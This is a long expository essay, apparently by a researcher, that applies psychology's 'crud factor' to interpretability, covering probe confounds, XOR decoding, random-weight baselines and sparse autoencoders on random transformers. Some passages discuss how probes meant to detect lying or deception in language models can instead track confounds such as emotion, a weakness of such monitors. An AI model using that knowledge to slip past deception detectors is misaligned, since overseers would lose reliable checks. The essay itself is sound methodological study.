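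The cut-off would affect a large part of the literature. Weinerová, Szűcs and Ioannidis (2022) collected 12,412 correlations by hand from 243 studies for *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*. A quarter were below 0.08 and half were below 0.17, so a cut-off of 0.10 would exclude more than a quarter of them, and Lykken's guess of 0.20 would exclude more than half. Not all of these correlations tested a hypothesis, and published correlations tend to be inflated. Starbuck (2006) and a colleague found that 14,897 correlations from three management journals averaged about 0.09. Two variables picked at random from those studies had a two-in-three chance of being significantly correlated.

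Some researchers use the higher limit. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* reports 198 correlations between tasks, with a median of 0.13, and compares them with a crud range of 0 to 0.20. It calls correlations in that range "nothing but noise", which misreads Meehl, because crud does not average out in a larger sample.

Disagreement over weak correlations is sharpest in large samples. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play* recounts a dispute over a study that linked emotional diversity to health in 37,000 people. The correlations were generally 0.10 or lower, with some as low as 0.02. Critics thought statistical artefacts were a more likely explanation than a real effect of emotional diversity. They objected to using the sample size to give weight to correlations that a number of unmeasured influences could have produced,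 not to the sample size itself.

Researchers studying a weak effect in a small sample may get even its direction wrong. Unlike crud, this problem goes away with more data. Davis-Stober et al. (2023) compared ordinary studies with an imaginary laboratory whose software assigns the labels "treatment" and "control" by coin flip. For an effect of 0.15 standard deviations and 45 people per group, their results were almost indistinguishable.

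### Small effects that matter

Other psychologists think the field is too quick to dismiss small effects. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that a correlation of 0.05 explains very little about a single event but may have consequences "in the not-very-long run". They call 0.20 a medium effect and 0.30 a large one. They expect a reported effect of 0.40 or more to be a gross overestimate that will rarely recur in a large sample.

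A simple model shows how a weak correlation can build up. Suppose a trait correlates at r with behaviour on each occasion, and everything else that affects the behaviour is independent from one occasion to the next. The trait's correlation with total behaviour over n occasions is then

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

If a trait correlates with an outcome at r = 0.05 on each occasion, and the outcomes are otherwise independent, the trait correlates at 0.45 with the total over 100 occasions. An insurer or a school could have good reason to care about such a trait.

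But a background correlation builds up in the same way. If the correlation of 0.05 exists only because social class influences both the trait and the behaviour, the total over 100 occasions will still correlate with the trait at 0.45. So Funder and Ozer's argument is a good reason to think that an effect of 0.05 can matter, but it doesn't address the objection that irrelevant variables correlate with the outcome just as strongly.

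Effects also don't always build up. In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues worry that psychologists have gone from dismissing all small effects to accepting all of them. Of the 48 articles that had cited a recent defence of small effects, 31 cited it to justify an effect's importance, and none considered any argument against the importance of the effect it had observed.

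Anvari and colleagues want anyone who calls an effect important or unimportant to give reasons that others can check. An effect may grow by being repeated, spreading from person to person or reaching many people. It may also shrink as people get used to it, resist it or return to where they started. One of their examples is a set of American marriage programmes based on research with middle-class couples. When offered to poorer couples at eight sites, the programmes had positive results at one site, none at six and negative results at one. Their proposal doesn't include a number, and it concerns the practical importance of an effect more than its value as evidence. Still, it rules out defending a correlation of 0.05 merely by pointing out that some small effects have mattered.

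A single cut-off is also unlikely to work across fields. *Crud (Re)Defined* leaves open whether researchers can estimate the crud factor at all. Its definition, quoted in *The regression trap*, refers to real nonzero correlations "between all variables in any given dataset" but gives no size for them. Meehl expected the average correlation to vary with the field and the instruments. The measurements support this, ranging from 0.08 among the British women's significant pairs to 0.44 between scales of one personality test. A cut-off of 0.10 would be too strict for some data and far too lenient for others.

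### Measuring the background for one outcome

Ferguson and Heene's procedure transfers to interpretability better than their number does. A researcher who thinks that some variable explains an outcome first lists other variables from the same dataset that are irrelevant to the theory, then correlates each of them with the outcome and looks at the spread, ignoring the signs if the theory does not predict one. The correlation of interest supports the theory to the extent that it stands out from that spread. The same steps work for a neural network, with irrelevant concepts in place of irrelevant survey questions.

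The number of irrelevant variables limits how much the comparison can show. If the favoured variable is just another background variable, it has a 1 in 16 chance of correlating more strongly than all 15 irrelevant variables. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 takes 19 irrelevant variables, and reducing it to 1 in 100 takes 99.

The irrelevant variables should be chosen because they fall outside the theory, not because they are known to be uncorrelated with the outcome. Choosing uncorrelated variables would make the background look smaller than it is. The variables should also be about as reliable as the variable of interest and come from the same kind of measurement. A yes-or-no question that 99% of people answer the same way cannot correlate above about 0.10 with one that splits them in half, even if the two are closely related. If the list were full of such questions, almost any ordinary variable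 would seem unusually strongly correlated with the outcome by comparison.

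## Why the representations of large models correlate with so many concepts

Background correlations between people's characteristics come partly from shared causes, such as social class, and partly from shared methods of measurement. Correlations in language models have similar sources, because the models learn from text in which concepts occur together, and probes read every concept from the same few thousand numbers. Some of the resulting correlations are crud, and others are errors that disappear with more data or a better procedure.

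### Concepts that occur together in text

Texts about hospitals tend to be sadder and more formal than texts about picnics, and to contain more numbers. A network that represents one of these properties therefore holds some information about the others.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, measured such overlaps in two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. To build each of 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted the representation of one word from that of its opposite, and averaged the differences. They then scored 360 words along every axis and compared the scores with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. Every axis correlated with the matching human scale, the weakest at just over 0.3 and the strongest at over 0.8. When people's ratings on two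 scales correlated, the corresponding axes also tended to align.

A direction for one concept will therefore often predict another that nobody was looking for. When Kozlowski and Boutyline moved a word's representation along one axis, the model's ratings of that word on other axes shifted roughly in proportion to how closely those axes aligned with the first. So the overlap affects the model's output as well as probe scores. The overlap is crud because it comes from the language itself and a larger sample of text will contain it too.

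A badly built dataset can tie two concepts together much more tightly than ordinary text does. If all the code in a dataset has Spanish comments and all the prose is in English, the labels don't determine which difference the probe should learn. One set of experiments tested such cases on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. The researchers defined 37 two-valued features, including language, tone, code and lying, and combined them in 663 pairs. For each pair, they trained a probe on two combinations, for example Spanish code against English prose, and tested it on the other two, Spanish prose and English code. They also repeated every experiment with the pairing reversed.

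A single strength score per feature, like a chess rating, predicted the winner for 96.5% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of some letters) were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. Making the weaker feature more blatant, such as by turning every sentence into a lie, changed the winner in only one of the 663 probe contests. The ranking was almost the same in four other models.

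A little geometry explains most of this. Measured from the midpoint of the data, suppose Spanish moves a representation by u and English by −u, while code moves it by v and prose by −v. The two training groups are then centred on u + v and −(u + v), so a simple probe points along u + v. English code is at v − u, and its score is

(v − u) · (v + u) = |v|² − |u|²

The score is positive if code moves the representation further than language does, and negative otherwise. The probe tracks whichever feature has the larger effect on the activations, regardless of what the researcher meant the labels to describe. If the deceptive statements in a dataset are also more emotional than the honest ones, a "deception" probe may mostly detect emotion.

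Adding counterexamples helps, but adding more data with the same confound doesn't. In these experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the training set. This kind of confound is therefore an error in the dataset, whereas the looser association between the same concepts in ordinary language is crud. The ranking needs some caution because the main probes averaged over every token in a passage, which favours features that mark every word, and because AI agents did most of the coding. One of the researchers put the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%.

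### What the words alone reveal

Many labels are already readable from the context-free token embeddings that a language model starts from.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to identify which of ten emotions matched a short description, such as "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball". Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The probe at the best layer was right 63.6% of the time, but a probe on the averaged token embeddings already reached 54.5%, so roughly five-sixths of the improvement over guessing was available before the first layer. A classifier that used only weighted word counts, without the model, scored 54.6%. This is close to the embedding probe's score, as expected, because averaging a text's embeddings discards the word order and leaves a compressed word count.

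Probes for Bloom's taxonomy are another example. The taxonomy sorts questions into six levels by how demanding they are, from recalling a fact to creating something new. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) reports 90% accuracy for the probes, compared with 17% for guessing. Word counts alone gave 73%, presumably because questions that begin with "design" are at a different level from those that begin with "list".

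Embeddings also encode relations between concepts. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) found that scores on axes such as kind–cruel vary mostly along three dimensions, much as human ratings do. Concepts therefore already overlap before the first layer.

Wording still influences representations in later layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to recover each token from its representation. The tokens were easy to recover in the earliest layers, hardest around the middle, and somewhat easier after that. The researchers also compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used nearly the same words but meant something else. At every depth, models sometimes placed the original closer to the sentence with similar words than to the paraphrase.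 Even models trained to compare meanings made this mistake when only an attribute or a relation had changed.

These correlations are crud too. A concept with a characteristic vocabulary really is decodable from the representation, and more examples only make the probe better at using that vocabulary. Researchers can subtract the vocabulary's contribution by comparing the probe with a word-count baseline or by using Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing. In the emotion experiment, subtracting the word-count baseline leaves nine percentage points, which may still include crud from other sources.

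### Weak correlations add up

A short calculation shows how much a probe can gain by combining weak correlations. Take d activations, x₁ to x_d, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a label y on the same scale. Suppose the activations are uncorrelated with one another, and that activation j correlates with the label at rⱼ. The best linear weight for each activation is then just rⱼ, so the prediction is ŷ = r₁x₁ + … + r_dx_d. Variances of uncorrelated terms add, which gives

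R² = Var(ŷ) / Var(y) = r₁² + r₂² + … + r_d²

An activation whose correlation with the label is r = 0.02 accounts for 0.04% of the variation in the label. Used alone, it would classify about 51% of examples correctly. A thousand such activations, if uncorrelated with one another, together account for 1,000 × 0.04% = 40% of the variation. They would classify 79% of examples correctly if the two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves of equal width.

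Real activations correlate with one another, which can raise or lower the total. If every pair of the thousand activations correlated at 0.1, and each activation correlated with the label at +0.02, the activations would mostly repeat the same information and the R-squared would be only 0.004. If half of the correlations with the label were −0.02 instead, the R-squared would be 0.44. The formula still holds exactly for a representation's principal components, which are directions chosen to be uncorrelated. A probe's score therefore depends on how many of those components carry some information about the label.

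Sampling error can produce the same 0.40. Activations unrelated to the label still correlate with it slightly in any finite sample, and the probe adds up these chance correlations too. The table compares the two cases for an ordinary least-squares probe with 1,000 uncorrelated, normally distributed activations. An R-squared below zero means the probe does worse than guessing the average.

| Training examples | r = 0.02 each: R² in training | r = 0.02 each: R² on new data | r = 0 each: R² in training | r = 0 each: R² on new data |
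|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

With 2,500 examples, the probe can't use the real correlations at all, though a probe with a penalty on large weights would do better. As the dataset grows, the accidental correlations vanish and the real ones, which are the crud, approach their full strength.

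A single direction can separate two groups of tasks well even when each activation separates them only very weakly, because the direction is a weighted sum of all the activations. In the uncorrelated case above, the direction from one group's average to the other's has weights proportional to the rⱼ, which makes it the best linear probe. This account is therefore compatible with an experiment that seems to count against it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports that a single direction separated 400 reasoning and factual-recall tasks exactly as well as a probe with 1,024 dimensions. It argues that if several weakly correlated properties, such as length and topic, had carried the distinction, the full probe would have done better by combining them. But the single direction also combines all 1,024 activations.

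### Wide random maps

A linear probe can read a concept from a network that hasn't learned it. The argument goes back to Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, who showed that a wide layer of random nonlinear functions can approximate a measure of similarity between inputs.

1. Choose a similarity k(x, x′) that is 1 when two inputs are identical and falls smoothly towards 0 as they move apart.
2. Approximate the target with similarities to some reference inputs: f(x) ≈ a₁k(x, x₁) + … + a_m k(x, x_m). With enough reference inputs, this works for any function that varies smoothly.
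3. Replace the similarity with random features. Draw random weights w and a random shift b, and compute z(x) = √2 cos(w · x + b). If w follows a bell curve, the product z(x)z(x′) averages out to a similarity of the required kind. With D random features, the typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√D.
4. Substitute this average into the formula from step 2 and collect the terms that belong to each random feature:

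f(x) ≈ Σⱼ zⱼ(x) · [(1/D) Σᵢ aᵢ zⱼ(xᵢ)]

The quantity in square brackets doesn't depend on x, so it is a fixed weight. The whole expression is a linear probe on D untrained random features.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tried this in a simulation. They drew two hidden numbers, passed them through 256 random cosines and then through an untrained two-layer network, and trained a linear probe to recover them. Once the network was about 100 units wide, the probe's R-squared was close to 1, as high as for a trained network. Other measures did differ between the trained and untrained networks, including how well the hidden numbers predict the representation.

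The correlations are real and hold on new data, so they count as crud. It is less certain how much of the crud in language models comes from this source. The theorem guarantees that some width is enough, but not that a few thousand dimensions are. The simulation had only two hidden numbers, and text varies in far more ways. The restriction to smooth functions also matters. Truth is not a smooth function of wording, because replacing "France" with "Spain" in a sentence about Paris barely changes the words but reverses the truth value. Experiments on networks with randomised weights test how far the argument applies in practice.

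### Features that share directions

Language models appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so a score along one direction is also slightly affected by many other features. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value (0 means a right angle and 1 the same direction). This is small, but close to the r = 0.02 in the example above.

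The overlaps are systematic, however. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia. Words that often occur together received similar directions, and this overlap helped the networks reconstruct the lists. For example, the presence of "December" helps a network reconstruct "Christmas". Earlier work had treated overlap between features mainly as noise that a network should minimise. Related words formed clear clusters when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker ones when it had 800. The clusters returned when the researchers penalised large weights, as developers of language models commonly do.

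Superposition can strengthen the correlations that concepts already have in text. More examples won't remove this effect from a given network. A wider network might show less of it, since in a smaller version of the experiment the overlaps disappeared once the network had as many dimensions as features.

A few directions can also account for much of the variation between concepts. If the 32 axes that Kozlowski and Boutyline studied had been at right angles, any three components would have accounted for about 9% of the variation among them. The top three accounted for more than 45% in the smaller Llama model and more than 33% in the larger one. The first component largely separated positive words from negative ones. A probe for honesty, safety or beauty can therefore score above chance by detecting that something is good. The 32 axes came from psychology surveys, and the variation among a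 wider range of concepts might be less concentrated.

Information can also still be decoded after the model has used it. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied Ministral 3 8B as it evaluated nested true-or-false expressions. For each step, they measured how many random dimensions were needed to separate the true cases from the false ones. The representations were easiest to separate just before the model wrote the result of a step, and they became harder to separate soon after. A trained probe could still read the result much later. A probe can therefore decode a concept at many positions where the model is no longer working on it.

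### The exclusive-or of arbitrary features

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is present, and a linear classifier can't learn it from the two features alone. If the four combinations are the corners of a square, the two corners where XOR is true are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) confirmed this on synthetic data, where a linear probe scored at chance and a probe that could multiply activations together scored perfectly. The best possible line gets three corners right, so a linear probe has to beat 75% before its score is evidence that the model represents the XOR itself.

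Sam Marks expected language models to follow the same rule and tried to prove a colleague wrong about it. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) describes how the attempt failed. Marks took statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. A linear probe at a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B could tell whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. There is no obvious reason for a model to track this. Marks tried several other pairs of features, and the probes were perfect or nearly so each time.

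If this holds widely, a probe can decode many more irrelevant concepts than anyone would list as features. The 37 features in the Qwen experiments form 666 pairs. Once a, b and their XOR are all linearly readable, so is every other yes-or-no function of a and b. For example, "a and b" is (a + b − XOR) / 2. A truth probe might therefore rely on rules about combinations of words, and checking for single suspicious words would not reveal this.

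Marks first considered that the XOR of two features, a and b, might appear by chance in any high-dimensional network, but shuffling the model's weights made the effect disappear. Marks then tentatively favoured the explanation that the model computes many useful features that each correlate slightly with some combination of a and b, and the probe adds them up. One commenter suggested that features interfere, so the model represents "Alice" a little differently when "not" is also present. If the difference is consistent, a probe can detect it. Another commenter pointed out that early layers run before it is settled which combinations later layers will use, so it may be useful to compute many in advance.

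Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, found a mechanism that lets a linear probe read functions a small network never had to compute. Newgas trained the network on 100 on-off inputs to report, for every pair, whether both were on. Each trained neuron gave each input one of two weights, one positive and one negative. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: A, with positive weights on both; B₁ and B₂, with a positive weight on only one; and C, with negative weights on both. Each group responds differently to the four combinations of inputs, so weighted sums of the groups' activations can produce any function of the two. "Both on" is approximately 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂). XOR, which the network never had to compute, is 6.7(B₁ + B₂ − 2C) using Newgas's example values.

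This mechanism also helps explain a puzzle that Marks raised. If b never varies in the training data, then a and the XOR of a and b fit the labels equally well. A probe that used both equally should fail once b changes. But Marks's truth probes worked on Bob's statements after training only on Alice's. In Newgas's network, reading an XOR takes larger weights than reading a single input, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights will rely mostly on the single input.

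A decodable XOR is crud by the usual test, since it holds on new examples, but not every XOR is decodable. A commenter who tried to replicate the result in another model, with the sentiment of Amazon reviews as one of the features, got more than 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on the XOR. Others tested Pythia-70m, a very small model, and beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in its training. A theorem by Jürgen Forster also implies that making every XOR of N independent features linearly readable, including XORs of three or more features, takes at least about 2^(N/2) dimensions. The 5,120 dimensions of LLaMA-2-13B are too few for 25 features.

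### Errors that resemble crud

Networks can also seem to encode everything because of mistakes in how researchers test them. The oldest explanation is that a space with many dimensions leaves a linear classifier a lot of freedom. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of dividing n points into two groups a linear classifier can reproduce. If the classifier has d adjustable weights and the points are in no special arrangement, the share of all possible labellings that it can fit perfectly is

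(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)]

where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. The share is 100% up to n = d, exactly half at n = 2d, and close to zero soon after that. A probe on BERT has 769 weights, counting the constant term. It can fit any labels on 769 examples and more than 99.9% of labellings of 1,400, but fewer than one in 10,000 labellings of 1,700.

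The probes in Marks's city experiments had about 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, so they could have fitted any labels. Their perfect fit to the training data therefore showed nothing, and only their score on held-out statements was evidence. Cover's result explains this kind of overfitting, but it doesn't explain the crud factor.

The best of many probe scores tends to overstate accuracy, even when all of them are measured on held-out data. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% at all 32 layers of a model and the researcher has 400 test examples. If the scores were independent, the best layer would reach about 55% on average, which would look significant if only that layer had been tested. Trying ten token positions at each layer would raise the best score to about 57%. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation is smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing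 the layer on one part of the data and reporting its score on another. Bollepally and colleagues did this in the emotion experiment. Their chosen layer scored 65.6% on the data used to choose it and 63.6% on the 800 examples they had set aside, a drop that sampling error alone could explain.

Dependence between examples is harder to notice. Suppose a researcher takes 100 tokens from each of 100 documents and treats them as 10,000 independent examples. If the label applies to whole documents, and scores of tokens from the same document correlate at 0.1, the variance of the result is larger than the researcher assumes by a factor of

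1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

The 10,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 920 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05, which had a p-value below one in a million with independent examples, now has a p-value of about 0.13.

Dependence can also inflate the accuracy. If a researcher gives the 100 documents random labels and then splits their tokens at random into training and test sets, a probe can learn to recognise each document by its topic and names. It may then score far above 50% on the test set, even though the labels are meaningless. Taking more tokens from the same documents makes this worse. The score falls back to chance if the researcher keeps all of each document's tokens in the same set.

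Dependence between the training and test sets sometimes lowers a probe's score. Some of Marks's probes were right less than half the time, which puzzled readers. Each city dataset was balanced, so if statements about India were true more often than average in the training set, they were true less often in the test set. A probe that had learned to label statements about India as true then did worse than guessing. The low scores did not appear in a new experiment with 10,000 inputs.

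### How far "almost every concept" goes

Marks described a general sense among interpretability researchers that one can probe absolutely anything out of a network. This is plausible only for concepts that people have names for, which tend to come with their own words, topics and styles. It is false for arbitrary labels. Cover's count shows that once there are many more texts than dimensions, almost none of the ways to divide the texts into two groups are linearly separable. A probe also wouldn't predict random labels on new texts.

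The evidence for those concepts is good but selective. The experiments cover 32 semantic axes, 37 text features, ten emotions, six levels of question and a few XORs. The researchers mostly chose properties they expected a model to represent or that are obvious from the words. Nobody drew these concepts at random from a larger list, so we can't use the results to estimate what share of all named concepts a probe would detect.

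Some simple properties are hard for a linear probe to read from a model's representations. In Marks's experiment, each of 10,000 inputs ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed". A linear probe on the last token's representation did badly at telling whether the word just before that token was "true". *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that a network can store a feature along a direction while other features interfere too much for a linear probe to read it.

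The claim that almost every concept correlates with a large model's representations is also much safer when it is about statistical significance than when it is about strength. With 100,000 independent examples, a correlation of 0.0062 along a fixed direction is significant at the 0.05 level. An ordinary named concept would have to be almost completely uncorrelated with that direction to fall below this threshold, which is unlikely because concepts share words, contexts and directions. Saying that most concepts can be decoded with 80% or 90% accuracy is an extrapolation, especially for concepts such as deception that depend on more than wording.

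## What probes and sparse autoencoders find in networks with random weights

A *random-weight baseline* is one way to measure the background. A researcher replaces some or all of the model's trained weights with random numbers, then trains a new probe on the resulting representations. If the new probe does as well as the original, the original score is no evidence that training gave the model the concept.

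### Early comparisons

In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) used an untrained network as a baseline for sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. They trained small nonlinear probes to read ten properties of a sentence from its vector. The untrained encoder had random weights, but its inputs were word vectors that another method had already learned from text. The table gives the probes' accuracy on five of the properties, in percent.

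| Property | Guessing | Average of the word vectors | Untrained encoder | Encoder trained to translate into French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | below 1 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Whether someone has swapped one word for another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
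| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |

Learning to translate made almost no difference to how well probes recovered tense. The word vectors already encode tense, and in 95% of the test sentences the main verb had the most common tense in the sentence. The untrained encoder preserved which words a sentence contained much better than the trained one. Probes detected a swapped word equally well from either encoder, but barely detected one from averaged word vectors. Conneau and colleagues attribute the untrained encoder's success to its architecture, but don't identify which part was responsible. Training clearly helped only with the two grammatical properties in the table, by 10 and 5.5 points.

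The baseline also depends on how much data the probe gets. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained probes for part of speech and for supertags, a much finer set of labels for a word's grammatical role. With all the labelled data, an untrained network scored within 3 points of the best trained one on part of speech and within 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it scored below every trained network, and even below giving each word its most common tag.

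Zhang and Bowman suspected that with plenty of data, their probes had memorised combinations of neighbouring words and the tags that went with them. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and the probes were more accurate on the untrained network than on any trained one. A random network passes on the words in scrambled form, and a probe with enough examples can learn to unscramble them. Training will therefore tend to look more important in a study with little probe data than in one with a lot.

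### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis ran a separate significance test on each of the thousands of small volumes in the scan, without correcting for the number of tests.

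In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) use "dead salmon" for any case where a full analysis returns an explanation for a system that can't contain the relevant mechanism. They collect examples from most of the field's methods, including maps of which inputs mattered to a network, probes, and even causal methods. In a small example of their own, they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. Several principal components at various layers correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

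The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because a random network processes its input and a dead fish does not. The salmon's correlations were due to chance, and a stricter threshold removes them. Méloux and colleagues expect the same of the individual correlations in their small example. But information about the review passes through a random network, so a probe can find correlations that are real, survive any correction and replicate on new reviews. Méloux and colleagues call these the harder cases, where the effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network.

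### Testing against randomised networks

Méloux and colleagues propose a test for the harder cases.

1. Decide what to randomise, for example every weight, or every weight except the token embeddings.
2. Make B randomised copies of the network.
3. Train and score a new probe on each copy, exactly as on the original. The copies' scores are the null scores.
4. Compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

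The added ones count the trained network itself. If it were another random copy, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any number of copies, but p can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which is about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100. If three of 100 copies score at least as high as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

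Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 randomised copies for each. For the first, sentiment in film reviews, they averaged BERT's representations over each text and trained linear probes on 1,000 texts, holding out a different tenth in each round. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. The later layers came closest to a significant difference.

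A random network can do this well because it still gives each token its own vector, though a random one. The average of those vectors carries information about how often each word appears, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. The test could still miss a moderate advantage for trained BERT, because with only 900 training examples a linear probe can easily overfit and its scores are noisy. The result therefore doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment.

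In the second task, probes trained on 500 sentences predicted part of speech. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and the effects were much smaller than when Méloux and colleagues compared BERT with always guessing the most common tag. They warn against concluding that the other layers lack information about part of speech. The comparison measures what training added, and much of the information about part of speech can be read from the token embeddings and is still readable after a pass through random layers.

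For the third task, they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Here they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R-squared of about 0.45, perhaps because place names in one region share word parts. Passing them through random layers lowered the R-squared to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and at the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random copies' scores.

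The lead is modest, and it amounts to twenty-five standard deviations mostly because the random copies differ so little from one another. It also depends on a baseline that had got worse by the final layer. A trained final layer with an R-squared of 0.42 would comfortably beat the random layers' 0.38, even though location would be harder to read from it than from the embeddings. A claim that the layers build up a map of the world therefore needs a comparison with the embeddings too.

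Meehl's objection to a null hypothesis of zero difference applies here as well. Training changes a network so thoroughly that, given enough data and enough copies, its score will nearly always differ from a random network's, and the p-value will be small for almost any concept that has something to do with language. The size of the trained network's advantage is more informative, and researchers should report it in the units of the score.

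Méloux and colleagues list other comparisons that need little compute, but some are no use for probes. One is to rotate the representations at random. A linear probe's weights can rotate with them, so an ordinary probe would score the same before and after, and the comparison makes sense only for claims about individual neurons. Another is to shuffle the labels, which tests the probe against chance and so brings back the zero null. A third is to use a partly trained version of the network, which would show whether the probe could already read the concept early in training.

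### How sparse autoencoders work

A researcher who trains a probe chooses the concept in advance. Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to break activations into parts without labels, to try to undo superposition, and then try to work out what each part responds to.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns a representation x into a much longer list of numbers z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

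z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are called latents. The function f sets most of them to zero, so only a few dozen or a few hundred are active for any one token. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

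An autoencoder can have more than 100,000 latents, so researchers use language models to label them. One model reads the passages where a latent is most active and writes a short description. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and the latent's automatic interpretability score measures how accurate those predictions are. Researchers have used high average scores as evidence that an autoencoder found the network's own features. But a latent's label, like a probe's result, rests on a correlation between activity and text, and unlike a probe's concept, the label is chosen after seeing the data.

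### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions of it. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had random weights, but each weight matrix kept the trained matrix's mean and variance. The third was randomized in the same way, except that it kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of its embeddings, with fresh noise each time a token appeared.

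They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of the trained and random versions similarly well. The trained and random versions differed more in small models. In the 70-million-parameter model, latents from the random versions scored relatively low. An earlier team had found that such scores separated trained from random one-layer models well.

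The control suggests that the high scores come from the consistency of the word vectors. When a word has the same vector each time it appears, a random network responds to it consistently, and an autoencoder can learn a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues give a simple argument for why random weights preserve such structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features out of many, x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z just as sparse. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations the outputs of a random nonlinear network were, if anything, easier to describe with a few active latents than the inputs were.

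The latents from trained and random models differed in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how much each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, it stayed low. One latent from a random model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark", but the labelling model described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

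### Replies from autoencoder researchers

The first version of the paper was titled "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", and some readers took it as a dead salmon result for the whole method. In *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the paper, an autoencoder researcher replied that latents for single tokens are the easiest kind to score well on, because a language model can easily check the description "activates on this token". All the latents from random models that the researcher had seen in the paper's appendix were of this kind. The researcher had also found a latent in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and did not expect a random model to produce one.

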